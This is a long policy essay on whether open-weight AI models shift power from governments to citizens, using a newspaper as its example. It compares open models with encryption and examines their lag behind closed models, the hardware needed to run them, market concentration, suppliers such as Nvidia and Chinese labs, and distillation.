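Strong encryption gives ordinary people an unusual advantage over a state. Suppose a ministry has a million computers, each able to break a 40-bit key in a month. Together they could do it in about three seconds, but an 80-bit key, the length Clipper used, would take them about 90,000 years. A newspaper needs almost no extra computing power to use the longer key, and it can add more bits if computers get faster. This assumes that the cipher has no hidden flaw and that the ministry can't steal the key.

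A model doesn't give the newspaper the kind of advantage over the ministry that encryption does. The ministry can run the same weights on its million computers, and the newspaper can't make the ministry's work a trillion times harder by changing a setting on its own copy, as it can with encryption. Extra computing power helps anyone who uses a model, whereas it is nearly useless against a sound cipher.

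Encryption also protects people who aren't using it for anything important. Diffie and Landau explain that an intelligence agency must decide in a fraction of a second whether to record a message. If few people encrypt, an encrypted message stands out and the agency records it. If many do, even with weak ciphers, the agency has more encrypted messages than it can store, so each additional user makes mass surveillance a little harder. Downloading an AI model doesn't have this effect. A second newspaper's copy may be a useful backup, but it doesn't slow down the ministry's model.

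Encryption also has limits. Blaze says it works well against wholesale interception but does "remarkably little" to stop investigators who target a particular person, because they can usually find the unencrypted message on a computer. The newspaper's offline workstation has the same weakness, since officials can seize it. But encryption still forces the ministry to choose whom to target, whereas with a model, it can read many more of the messages it has already collected.

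Encryption software also takes far fewer resources to make than a frontier AI model. A graduate student wrote Snuffle, and one programmer wrote PGP. If the government had stopped both men, someone in another country could have written similar programs, and anyone with the MIT Press book could have scanned in PGP. Even a small AI model with a billion weights would fill 500,000 printed pages, at 2,000 weights per page. More importantly, few organisations can train a frontier model, so a government trying to prevent publication has far fewer people to watch.

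A ban on publishing new models could therefore work better than the ban on exporting encryption did, at least against companies the government can regulate. It would do little about existing models, and it would need cooperation from other countries whose companies can train good models. The crypto wars are better evidence that governments can't recall software than that they can't prevent the release of future models.

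Encryption is also more defensive. It can hide a criminal's plans, but it doesn't help him find a flaw in a hospital's network or write the code to exploit it. Law enforcement agencies warned in the 1990s that strong encryption would prevent them from catching criminals. Blaze reports that police met encryption in only six of 3,194 legal wiretaps in 2010, and that it never stopped them from getting the evidence. Those figures predate Apple and Google's 2014 decision to encrypt smartphones by default, which brought new complaints from the FBI. Even if the old warnings about encryption were exaggerated, Amodei could still be right about biology, because he fears a tool that helps people carry out attacks, not just conceal them.

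Some privacy advocates doubt that the tactics that won the crypto wars will work again. In a keynote speech on the website of Signal, whose messaging service depends on strong encryption, the speaker says advocates cannot "rinse and repeat" the 1990s approach, and objects that companies now push for ever more data to train and run their AI systems. Encrypting a message on its way to a company doesn't stop the company from using it once it arrives. Running a model offline avoids that problem.

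Clipper's failure may also be a poor guide to whether a government could build controls into AI hardware. Customers had little reason to buy a special chip for encryption when ordinary software could do the job. But people who run large models already buy expensive chips from a few manufacturers. A government that wanted a back door or a remote switch in those chips would need to persuade only those manufacturers, and their customers would have few alternatives.

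## How close a model citizens can run comes to the best ones

A newspaper that can download a model still needs one good enough for its work, and perhaps one nearly as good as the ministry's. Several organisations measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best ones in 2026. Epoch AI compared models on a wide mix of benchmarks, or standard tests, while Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks they can finish. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026) summarises, in Chinese, a report Hugging Face published that autumn. Two other estimates, in the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and on Epoch AI's findings page, *Open-weight models*, cover only hacking.

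| Who measured | Month in 2026 | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | An average of many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| AISI | July | Hacking tests | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October | Hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| Hugging Face | November | A combined leaderboard | 2 to 5 months |

### How the organisations count months

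Epoch AI combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the world's leading model had not been clearly better. The lag, measured as the time since that date, averaged four months.

The four-month estimate depends heavily on what "clearly better" means. To allow for noise in the scores, the researchers recalculated the index many times from random samples of its data. They counted an open model as having caught up if it won at least 5% of these comparisons, so a model could pass while probably still being worse. When they required its main score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap between open models and the frontier also suggests a longer lag. It was eight points, or about seven months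 of progress if the frontier rises by 14 points a year, as Epoch AI estimates.

AISI measured the lag between release dates. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 came out in June and matched closed models from February on one set of tests, so it was four months behind. The lag then grows until a better open model comes out. Lambert (2026) writes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that a new open model causes excitement every four to six months. If a model is four months behind at release and its successor arrives five months later, its users will be nine months behind by then, and six and a half months behind on average over that period.

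An open model can also be only about three months behind one closed model and still far behind the best, because closed models have improved so fast. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older, on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2 scored 51, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

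In AISI's tests, the open model GLM-5.2 fell behind on a long cyberattack but not on short tasks. Models first had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some easy enough for a data analyst and others meant for security experts. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at every level of difficulty. Models then had to attack simulated company networks. One attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled, and finished about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out such a long plan. AISI trusts this result less than the first because there were fewer networks than short tasks, and none of the networks had active defenders.

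The evidence on whether the lag is shrinking is mixed. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models have since narrowed the gap on its tests. But it warned that they might not repeat the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. Epoch AI's October estimate, which used the newer GLM-5.3, partly supports that warning. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also judged GLM-5.2 much less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. On general ability, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months in October 2025, slightly less than in 2026.

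Lambert builds open models but finds the excitement about them overblown. In February he thought their lag behind the best models was holding steady at about six months, and he expected six to nine months to remain normal. About six months seems a fairer summary of the evidence than four, at least for someone who wants to use the best open model every day and not just on the day it comes out.

### From months to length of task

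Mozilla based its estimate on data from METR, a research non-profit that measures models' time horizons. A model with a time horizon of two hours completes about half the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. According to Mozilla, the horizon of the best closed models doubles every 5.5 months, which makes it possible to turn a lag into a ratio:

ratio = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

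The closed model can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the open model can. Mozilla gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, so an open model 4.4 months behind it would have a horizon of about seven hours.

Mozilla concludes that open and closed models can both handle tasks under eight hours and that neither can handle tasks over twelve. Those cutoffs are too neat, because a model still fails half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon. A reporter who gives an open model a seven-hour job can expect it to fail fairly often, and a closed model would probably do better. Opus 4.6 was also seven months old when Mozilla published its September edition, so some closed models could probably manage longer tasks by then.

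The ratio depends on how fast models improve as well as on the lag. If closed models' horizons doubled every four months, a lag of 4.4 months would mean closed models could handle tasks 2.1 times as long as open models could. If progress sped up, the ministry's practical advantage could grow even if open models stayed the same number of months behind.

Mozilla also estimates that the horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This is hard to believe, because Epoch AI's index doesn't show the gap narrowing that fast, and developers who catch up partly through distillation can't easily overtake the models they copy. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Raffi Krikorian described the report as partly advocacy.

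### Strong at code, weaker elsewhere

How close open models come to the best ones varies widely by kind of work, which an average doesn't show. Hugging Face compared models on DeepSWE, a software engineering test in which every model used the same tools. The open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the tasks, compared with 70% for Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the top model. But on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, the closed GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, the open DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%, and most of the open models scored less than 10%.

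Lambert expects open models to stay closest in coding, because developers can train on public code and check automatically whether a program works. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the newest open models can do much of the coding work that made Anthropic rich. By contrast, they say nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, even though it caused a sensation in January 2025.

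Two of Mozilla's comparisons are closer to what a newspaper does. One tested professional office work, and human experts' ratings put Kimi K3 92 Elo points behind Fable 5. That gap means experts would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time, which is a real advantage, but K3 would still win more than a third of the comparisons.

In the other test, models had to find several facts hidden in a text of a million tokens (the word fragments that models read). Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89%, and DeepSeek's open V4-Pro scored 41%. The gap could matter a great deal to reporters searching an archive for a payment on page 212 that explains a letter on page 31,000. They can partly get around the open model's weakness by splitting the archive into small batches, having the model list every name, date and payment in each, and then searching the lists. But this takes more work, and they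 could still miss a connection that nobody thought to list.

Benchmarks may also overstate how good open models are. Epoch AI reports that they tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at raising scores on public ones. The gap can also change with the tests used. At the start of September, Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis' index. Later that month, after Artificial Analysis had changed its tests, Tom's Hardware found Kimi K3 nine points behind the leader. The two gaps aren't directly comparable, partly because a new closed model had also come out, but they are a reason not to trust a difference of two or three points.

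### Open but not runnable

Nearly all these results come from models running in data centres. To use one offline, the newspaper needs a machine with enough memory to hold the weights. The sum is simple:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1,400 GB at 4 bits each. A model with 27 billion weights, such as Alibaba's popular Qwen3.8-27B, takes up only 13.5 GB at the same precision. At 16 bits per weight it would take up 54 GB, so quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, can determine whether a model fits on an ordinary machine. The machine also needs some memory for the text the model is working on.

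Kimi K3's published file is 1,560 GB, slightly larger than calculated. Tom's Hardware reports that vLLM, a program for running models, needs at least eight Nvidia GB300 data-centre chips to run it, and more for heavy use. Mozilla's configuration lists 64 or more chips. In its report, Mozilla describes such a model as open but says most people who have it cannot run it.

The smaller model fits on a gaming graphics card. In August 2025, Epoch AI put the price of Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory, at under $2,500. The newspaper would need 49 of these cards, costing around $120,000, just to store Kimi K3, plus machines to hold and connect them. A server with eight data-centre chips would probably cost several times as much. The newspaper could keep most of the weights in cheaper memory or on disk, but the model would then answer very slowly.

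Mozilla scored the best open models by the hardware they need:

- The best one that fits on a single server scored 52.6 on Artificial Analysis' index, ten points below the top.
- The best one that fits on a single graphics chip scored 40, or 23 points below the top.

The newspaper may not be able to afford even "a single graphics chip". Inkling-Small, one of the models Tom's Hardware mentions, runs on one chip but needs at least 180 GB of memory, far more than any gaming card has. For an editor with one workstation, the 23-point gap matters much more than the three-point gap between the best open and closed models in a data centre.

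More encouragingly, Epoch AI's August 2025 study of home hardware found that models running on one top gaming card matched the world's best models from six to twelve months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion weights, scored 74% on a test of graduate-level science questions in July 2025. OpenAI's o1, then one of the most capable models, had scored 75% seven months before. Vitalik Buterin's guess that laptops will trail supercomputers by about five years looks too pessimistic by comparison, although a good gaming card is more powerful than a typical laptop.

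Epoch AI adds that the actual lag may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. If the lag is six to twelve months and Mozilla's doubling time applies, the best closed model could do tasks between 2.1 and 4.5 times as long as the newspaper's model can. This estimate is rough because Epoch AI measured the lag on exam questions and similar tests, not on long tasks.

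Models with under a billion weights made up 83% of downloads of models whose size was known, and those with over 100 billion made up 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese account of Hugging Face's summer report. Many of the small models are probably components that software downloads automatically, so these figures don't show what citizens prefer. But they suggest that few people run anything close to Kimi K3 themselves.

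The newspaper could instead rent a server for Kimi K3, the most capable open model, or pay a company that already hosts it. Either option would give it a model closer to the frontier, but the leaked pages would leave the office.

### Models the public never gets

All the lag estimates measure from closed models that somebody could test. Epoch AI warns that leading laboratories don't always release their most capable models, for safety or commercial reasons, so its average lag may be too low. If a laboratory gives a government agency a new model three months before the public gets it, an open model that catches up four months after the public release will be seven months behind the agency's. At Mozilla's doubling time, the agency's model could by then complete tasks 2.4 times as long as the open model could. A newspaper running a model on a gaming card, already six to twelve months behind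 the public frontier, would be nine to fifteen months behind the agency, and the ratio would rise to between 3.1 and 6.6.

The US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, which shows how such a head start can arise. But with Mythos 5, Anthropic's partners got a model that refused less than the public's Fable 5 and was no cleverer. An open-weight model can also give the newspaper fewer refusals, as GLM-5.2 did for Hugging Face.

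AISI considers the lag useful because it gives people with access to the best closed models time to repair their systems before attackers can download something similar. This argument is reasonable for hospitals and power stations. But a lag that gives a government time to prepare for criminals also gives it a head start on everyone else, including reporters. Deliberately lengthening the lag to improve security would weaken the premise that citizens can run models close to the best ones.

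Not every ministry gets early access, however. An American agency might, and perhaps one in an allied country, but a ministry elsewhere may have no arrangement with the leading laboratories. Like the newspaper, it may even use open-weight models to avoid sending documents to a foreign company. The two sides would then have the same models, and the ministry's advantage would come from its budget.

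### Running a thousand copies

A larger budget buys more copies of a model. Suppose the leaked archive holds 20 million words and the newspaper's workstation can read 500 words a second. It will finish in about 11 hours, which is fast enough. A ministry with a thousand such machines could finish in 40 seconds. Its main advantage, though, is that in 11 hours it could read a thousand archives of that size, such as ten years of email from every journalist in the country. That capacity is useful to a government that wants to watch everyone but not to the newspaper.

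More copies also mean more attempts at a difficult problem. If each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a model completes a task once in a hundred tries, such as finding a way into a well-protected computer, ten attempts give it about a 10% chance of success and a thousand make success almost certain. AISI estimates that one long run on its simulated networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. At that price, the newspaper could afford ten runs for $460 and a ministry could afford a thousand for $46,000, both using the same weights. In practice, the ministry's advantage would be smaller than these odds suggest, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and so their attempts would not be fully independent. The advantage also depends on someone being able to tell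 which attempt succeeded, so a thousand drafts of an editorial don't help much if a person has to read them all.

The ministry can also let each copy think for longer, which Toby Ord argues partly makes up for a smaller training run. A rich user of an open model may therefore get better answers than a poor user of a slightly stronger closed one. The lag estimates don't reflect this effect of budget because they usually compare models under similar conditions.

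A ministry may not own this much computing power, but it can rent it from the few large companies that own most AI compute or, in some countries, order those companies to help. The newspaper can rent it too, but can afford much less.

Falling prices help the newspaper do what the ministry could do a year earlier. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls each year to between a fifth and a tenth of what it was. A job that costs the ministry $46,000 today might cost the newspaper between $4,600 and $9,200 next year. But the paper finds that much of the progress on difficult benchmarks came from using more expensive models, so the best results at any given time will probably remain too expensive for the newspaper.

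### When last year's model is enough

An editor can judge whether an open model is close enough by asking whether last year's best model could have done the job. That model could usually sort contracts, translate letters, transcribe interviews and pick out payments. An open model running on a gaming graphics card may already do this work well, and later models will do it better.

For the work developers give open models, cost and setup seem to be bigger obstacles than the lag behind the best models. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named high infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge in using open models, 26% named security, privacy or compliance, and only 17% said the models didn't perform well enough. Developers choose tasks they think a model can do, so this doesn't prove that open models are good at everything.

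The gap between models matters more when the other side's model makes a newspaper's task harder. If a government ministry uses a frontier model to look for weaknesses in the newspaper's network and the newspaper checks it with an older model, the newspaper may miss the flaws that only the better model can find. It can reduce the risk by keeping its most sensitive files offline, which protects them better than a slightly stronger model would.

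An attacker whose model is months behind the best ones can still succeed against someone who is slow to update. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users hadn't received them yet. The model only had to be good enough to produce a working attack before the update arrived. A newspaper could use the same ability to test its own systems, but it would have to do so within the same few days.

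An investigation into old corruption can still succeed if the reporters have to wait for a better open model. The leaked contracts won't change, so if this year's model can't untangle the ownership of a building firm, the reporters can try again in twelve months, when they may have what the ministry has today. But the ministry can also wait, which puts the source at risk. Any letter the newspaper prints stays in the public record, and officials can compare its wording with their employees' emails again each time they get a better model. The reporters should therefore be more careful about what they publish than today's models would require.

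## Whether open weights weaken corporate monopoly, and who supplies them

The newspaper can wait a year for a better open model only if somebody releases one. Businesses that want to escape a dominant AI company also need new releases, and they have to be willing to use them. Usage records and surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that open models are much cheaper than closed ones, but most of the money still seems to go to a few developers of closed models.

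### Prices and traffic

A million tokens of output cost $4.40 with the open GLM-5.2 and $50 with Claude Fable 5, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, a news page that summarises Hugging Face's autumn report. At those prices, five million tokens for the newspaper's project would cost $22 instead of $250. A company producing a thousand times as much would save $228,000 if GLM-5.2, the weaker model, could do the work.

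OpenRouter provides the best public record of whether such prices change what people use. Developers send it their requests, and it passes them to any of more than 400 models for a fee of about 5% (SiliconANGLE, *Stripe reportedly finalizes deal to buy AI model router OpenRouter*, 2026). Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that closed models processed 80% of OpenRouter's tokens in an average month. But in June 2026 the investor Tunguz put open models' share at 69.1% of the traffic he could classify. In August, by Mozilla's count, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens were open, and Chinese developers had built seven of them. DeepSeek also overtook Google in number of requests that month, after Google had led for 51 weeks.

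However, OpenRouter is a poor guide to the whole market. Nagle and Yue estimate that it handles just under 1% of the market, and developers who sign up for a service that makes switching easy are probably readier to switch than most. Its figures also leave out direct purchases, such as a bank buying Claude from Anthropic. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup*, relaying a December CNBC report, gives Chinese laboratories 75% of OpenRouter's tokens over two weeks, but American models 81% of the market for app downloads in the third quarter.

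### The three-provider figure

Supporters of open weights often point to how concentrated the AI market is. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan of Reflection, which develops open-weight models, writes that three providers account for about 88% of American enterprises' use of AI through programming interfaces. He thinks this lets those providers set prices and dictate terms.

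In November 2025, the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 495 people who make decisions about AI at American companies (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025, *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*). It asked what share of each company's work went to each model, weighted the answers by the company's scale and checked the results against published accounts. It estimated that Anthropic had 40% of the work, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Open models had 11%, down from 19% a year earlier, and Chinese open models had only 1%.

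These are estimates of money spent, so they may barely count a company that runs an open model on its own computers and pays nobody for access. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, the company it ranks first, though it has also invested in OpenRouter. The survey is also a year old. The technology blog DSHR (2026), citing a Bloomberg analysis from September, reports that American closed models have been losing enterprise customers to cheaper Chinese open ones.

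Even with 88% of the market between them, the three companies were competing with each other. OpenAI had half the market in 2023, when Anthropic had 12%. Open models can't explain the later decline in OpenAI's share, because their own share was falling for part of that time.

| Who measured | When | What they counted | Open models' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | 2025 | Tokens on OpenRouter | 20% |
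| Tully and colleagues | November 2025 | Spending by American enterprises | 11% |
| Tunguz | June 2026 | Tokens on OpenRouter | 69.1% |
| Mozilla | July 2026 | "Real-world AI usage" | About a third, but 4% of revenue |

A large share of tokens can bring in a small share of the money. Nagle and Yue found that closed models cost six times as much on average. If that ratio still held when open models had 69.1% of the tokens, their share of revenue would be:

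(0.691 ÷ 6) ÷ (0.691 ÷ 6 + 0.309) ≈ 27%

Closed models would still collect almost three-quarters of the revenue, which funds the next round of training. Open models' low share is partly good for customers, because it means they pay less, but it also makes it harder to finance open models by selling access to them.

Competition from open models might also force closed developers to cut their prices, which would help customers who never switch. This is hard to measure. UA.News reports that the average price of a paid token on OpenRouter fell by 83% between January and November 2026, but customers moving to cheaper models would lower that average even if no developer cut its prices.

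### Why customers pay more

Nagle and Yue looked for cases in which OpenRouter's customers had used a closed model even though an open one was both cheaper and better on benchmarks. In their simulation, switching to the open model would have saved customers between $104 million and $146 million in 2025, more than half of their spending on the platform. Scaled up to the whole market, the saving was between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion, with a preferred estimate of $24.8 billion.

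That last step assumes that the other 99% of the market chooses models much as OpenRouter's customers do. The estimate also uses only prices and benchmark scores to judge whether two models are interchangeable. Customers may have good reasons to prefer one anyway, such as the cost of rewriting and retesting software, distrust of a foreign developer, or experience that the open model does worse on real work than on benchmarks. Nagle and Yue acknowledge this and don't claim that the customers were foolish. The $24.8 billion is better understood as a rough estimate of how much customers will pay for things that benchmarks and price lists leave out.

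The result still matters for the monopoly claim, because a supplier that can charge six times as much as a comparable rival and keep its customers has some market power, even though anyone may download the rival's product.

Habit may explain part of it. In another Menlo survey, from mid-2025, only 11% of teams had changed their model provider in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, according to National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*. OpenAI could decline rapidly even though few teams switched, because spending had more than doubled in about six months and Anthropic could overtake it by winning new work. An open-weight developer could do the same while the market keeps growing, but would find it harder once growth slows.

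The difficulty of running an open model explains more. In May 2026, Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. But only 51% of those using open models had put them into a working product, compared with 63% for closed models. Mozilla found that people who had given up on open models complained more about day-to-day operation than those still using them, but no more about cost or legal compliance.

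The gap is wider at larger companies. Among professional developers using closed models, 54% at businesses with 2 to 50 employees had put them into production, compared with 73% at companies with more than 1,000. For open models, the share stayed between 53% and 57% regardless of company size. SlashData blames immature tools rather than a lack of money or expertise, since large companies have plenty of both. Large companies might also get better support and contracts from closed developers, which would produce the same pattern. Either way, small businesses show almost no gap, so an organisation the size of the newspaper seems about as likely to get an open model working as a closed one.

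### Concentration among open models

Open models could free customers from OpenAI and Anthropic and still leave them dependent on one or two open developers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examines this using Hugging Face's records of 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. Several of the researchers work for Hugging Face. They counted each user at most once a day per model, and in most of their analysis ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software keeps downloading old models that nobody is really using.

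Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60% of downloads of open-weight models. The image generator Stable Diffusion then attracted thousands of amateurs, who adapted it to particular artistic styles, and the three companies' share collapsed. In the year to August 2025, models from unaffiliated users and online groups accounted for more than half of downloads. Chinese developers' share was 17.1%, passing that of American developers, at 15.8%, for the first time. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together accounted for 14%, and concentration had begun to rise again.

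Longpre and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the market shares. A monopoly scores 1, and ten equal competitors score 0.1. Menlo's figures for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google give:

0.40² + 0.27² + 0.21² ≈ 0.28

The download shares for the year to August 2025 give only about 0.05. But this figure makes the supply of open models look more diverse than it is, because many of the most popular "developers" don't train models from scratch. Three groups that repackage other people's models, often by quantising them, had over 22% of downloads. These groups are useful to the newspaper, which will probably use one of their files. But if Alibaba stopped releasing models, they would have no new Qwen to repackage.

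More recent figures suggest greater dependence on China. In March 2026 Hugging Face reported that Chinese models had 41% of downloads over the previous year, and that people had made more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen. The 41% isn't directly comparable with Longpre and colleagues' 17.1%, which covers an earlier year and excludes older models. Hugging Face also wrote that the 200 most popular models account for 49.6% of all downloads. This looks like a mistake, because Longpre and colleagues give that percentage for 2,875 models, the combined top 200s from every week of their study.

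### Why a company gives away an expensive model

Companies that spend heavily on a model and then publish it usually do so because they sell something people use with the model. Suppose a job requires $60 in fees for a rival's closed model and $40 of computing. At $100 per job, customers want 1,000 jobs, and the company that owns the computers earns $40,000. If that company publishes an equally good model, the rival loses its fees and the price falls to $40. Customers might then want 3,000 jobs, which would raise the company's income to $120,000.

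This reasoning fits chipmakers and cloud companies best. Amazon released its first open-weight model in December 2026. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint, told CNBC that open models may bring work to companies' cloud services and hardware, but she was less sure that they would bring lasting revenue. Meta instead wanted to avoid depending on another company's model. A young company like Moonshot can use a free model to become known and then sell access to it.

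A company with such a motive doesn't have to be generous to release open weights, so its support may be more reliable than a promise. But the motive could disappear if the computing company were able to sell its own model for $60 a job, because it would then have to weigh those fees against the extra computing it could sell by giving the model away.

Meta seems to have reconsidered in this way. Less than two years after Mark Zuckerberg called open source "the path forward", Meta replaced Llama with Muse Spark, a closed model that Axios reported on in April 2026. In August it released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, according to Hindustan Times. That was about 16 months after Llama 4, long enough for the best closed models' time horizon to grow about sevenfold at the rate Mozilla estimates. Open models' share of enterprise spending had already fallen in 2025, which Tully and colleagues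 partly blame on Llama's stagnation.

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Hugging Face presents gpt-oss as one of several attempts to meet Western demand for alternatives to Chinese models. But OpenAI earns its money from closed models, so it has little reason to release an open model good enough to replace them.

Chinese laboratories moved towards open weights fastest. After the success of DeepSeek's R1, Baidu went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, and ByteDance and Tencent each released eight to nine times as many models as before. Baidu and another developer, MiniMax, had previously favoured closed models. Alibaba has another reason to release open models, because it is investing in chips to run them in Chinese data centres. These companies could stop releasing open models just as quickly, and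 the Chinese government could order any of them to do so.

On 16 August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla calls the first rise in an open model's list price. Other hosts can undercut DeepSeek only if the old price covered the cost of computing. If DeepSeek had been selling at a loss to attract customers, prices would have to rise for everyone except users, like the newspaper, who run the model on their own machines.

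### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Nvidia has the clearest commercial reason to keep publishing models, since almost everyone who runs one buys its chips. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reports that the company plans to spend $26 billion on open-weight models over five years. The American public research programme in NTIA's comparison had requested a tenth of that, $2.6 billion over six years. In November Nvidia said it had committed more than $100 billion to its own computing over the next five years and expected a growing share to support training open models.

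Open models may also protect Nvidia from its largest customers. Google designs its own chips, and a closed developer that dominated the market could do the same or demand lower prices. Thousands of smaller companies running open models can't do either. But Nvidia also supplies and invests in OpenAI and Anthropic, so it has reason to support open models without wanting them to ruin the closed ones.

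Nvidia's commitment to open models may depend heavily on its chief executive, Jensen Huang. He left the post for 11 days late in 2026, and Mint's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 4 as Jensen Huang returns as CEO* reports that supporters of open models wondered whether the company would stay as committed without him. When he returned, Nvidia announced a new family of open models, Nemotron 4, and called open models "a long-term commitment". It plans to release the first of the main versions in early 2027.

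On 3 September Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Estrada (2026) calculates that this is about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue and concludes that Nvidia is paying for its central position in open-source AI. A year earlier, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia. HotHardware's *It's Official* reports that he had called concentration of power "the biggest risk in AI".

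When Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face, it promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. Fortune (2026) suggests a subtler risk, that developers will design models for Nvidia's hardware because those will be the easiest to launch on the site. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) describes the purchase as part of an effort to tighten Nvidia's grip on the software that AI developers use. Two people told Reuters that the US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI (carried by NDTV as *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*). Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

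If it does, one company will make most of the chips, contribute more open models than anyone else and own the main place to find them. This hardly affects a model the newspaper already has, but it could make the next one harder to find, especially if it came from a competitor. The US government could also influence Hugging Face more easily, because Nvidia needs officials' permission to sell its best chips to China and might not want to quarrel with them over a model hosted on the site.

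### Models from public institutions and non-profits

Some suppliers have no chips or cloud services to sell. Mozilla praises a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. The model, Apertus, comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. At 4 bits per weight, the smaller one needs 4 GB and fits easily on the newspaper's gaming card, while the larger one needs 35 GB, slightly too much for it. In the United States, the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, develops a similarly open family of models called OLMo.

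Far fewer people use such models than commercial ones. The Allen Institute was not among the ten most downloaded developers in Longpre and colleagues' figures for the year to August 2025. Universities and non-profits accounted for about 15% of downloads of the most popular models in 2025, almost the same share as in 2022, and much of that was for small tools rather than chatbots. No public institution has a budget close to Nvidia's, so none is likely to publish a rival to the best commercial models soon.

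Publicly funded models are more valuable as a fallback. If every company stopped publishing weights, the newspaper could still get a model good enough to sort contracts, perhaps with a new version every year or two. It would then depend on a government, but not necessarily its own. Swiss officials have little reason to protect a ministry in another country. South Korea has chosen five companies to build competitive national models. Citizens would be safer if several governments did this independently than if only one did.

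### If developers could no longer copy closed models

Even developers who want to keep publishing good models may need to train them on the outputs of closed models, a practice called distillation. Dario Amodei and the White House adviser Michael Kratsios have accused Chinese developers of catching up this way, while the industry letter defended some uses of distillation. People disagree about whether it is lawful and how much of open models' progress it explains.

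A developer without access to another company's weights would typically distil a model as follows:

1. It writes a large number of prompts that call for a particular skill, such as repairing a program.
2. It sends them to the closed model and saves the answers.
3. It throws away the bad answers, which for programs it can often do automatically by running them.
4. It fine-tunes its own model on the rest.

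Distillation supplies expert examples that would be slow and expensive to write by hand, but developers still need a model to fine-tune. Somebody first had to train Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights on an enormous amount of text, so distillation can't fully explain K3. Developers can also improve a model by letting it attempt problems and rewarding correct answers, which requires a way to check the answers but no stronger model.

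The available evidence doesn't settle whether copying closed models is the main cause of open models' success. Longpre and colleagues found no growth in the popularity of models known to use distillation, but a developer that had broken a competitor's rules would be unlikely to say so in its documentation. Open models are close to the frontier in coding but far behind in some scientific work. If copying were the main cause, they might be close in both, since closed models answer scientific questions too. But distillers may have concentrated on coding because it makes the most money. Amodei has a commercial interest in the view that his competitors' success comes from copying his company's products.

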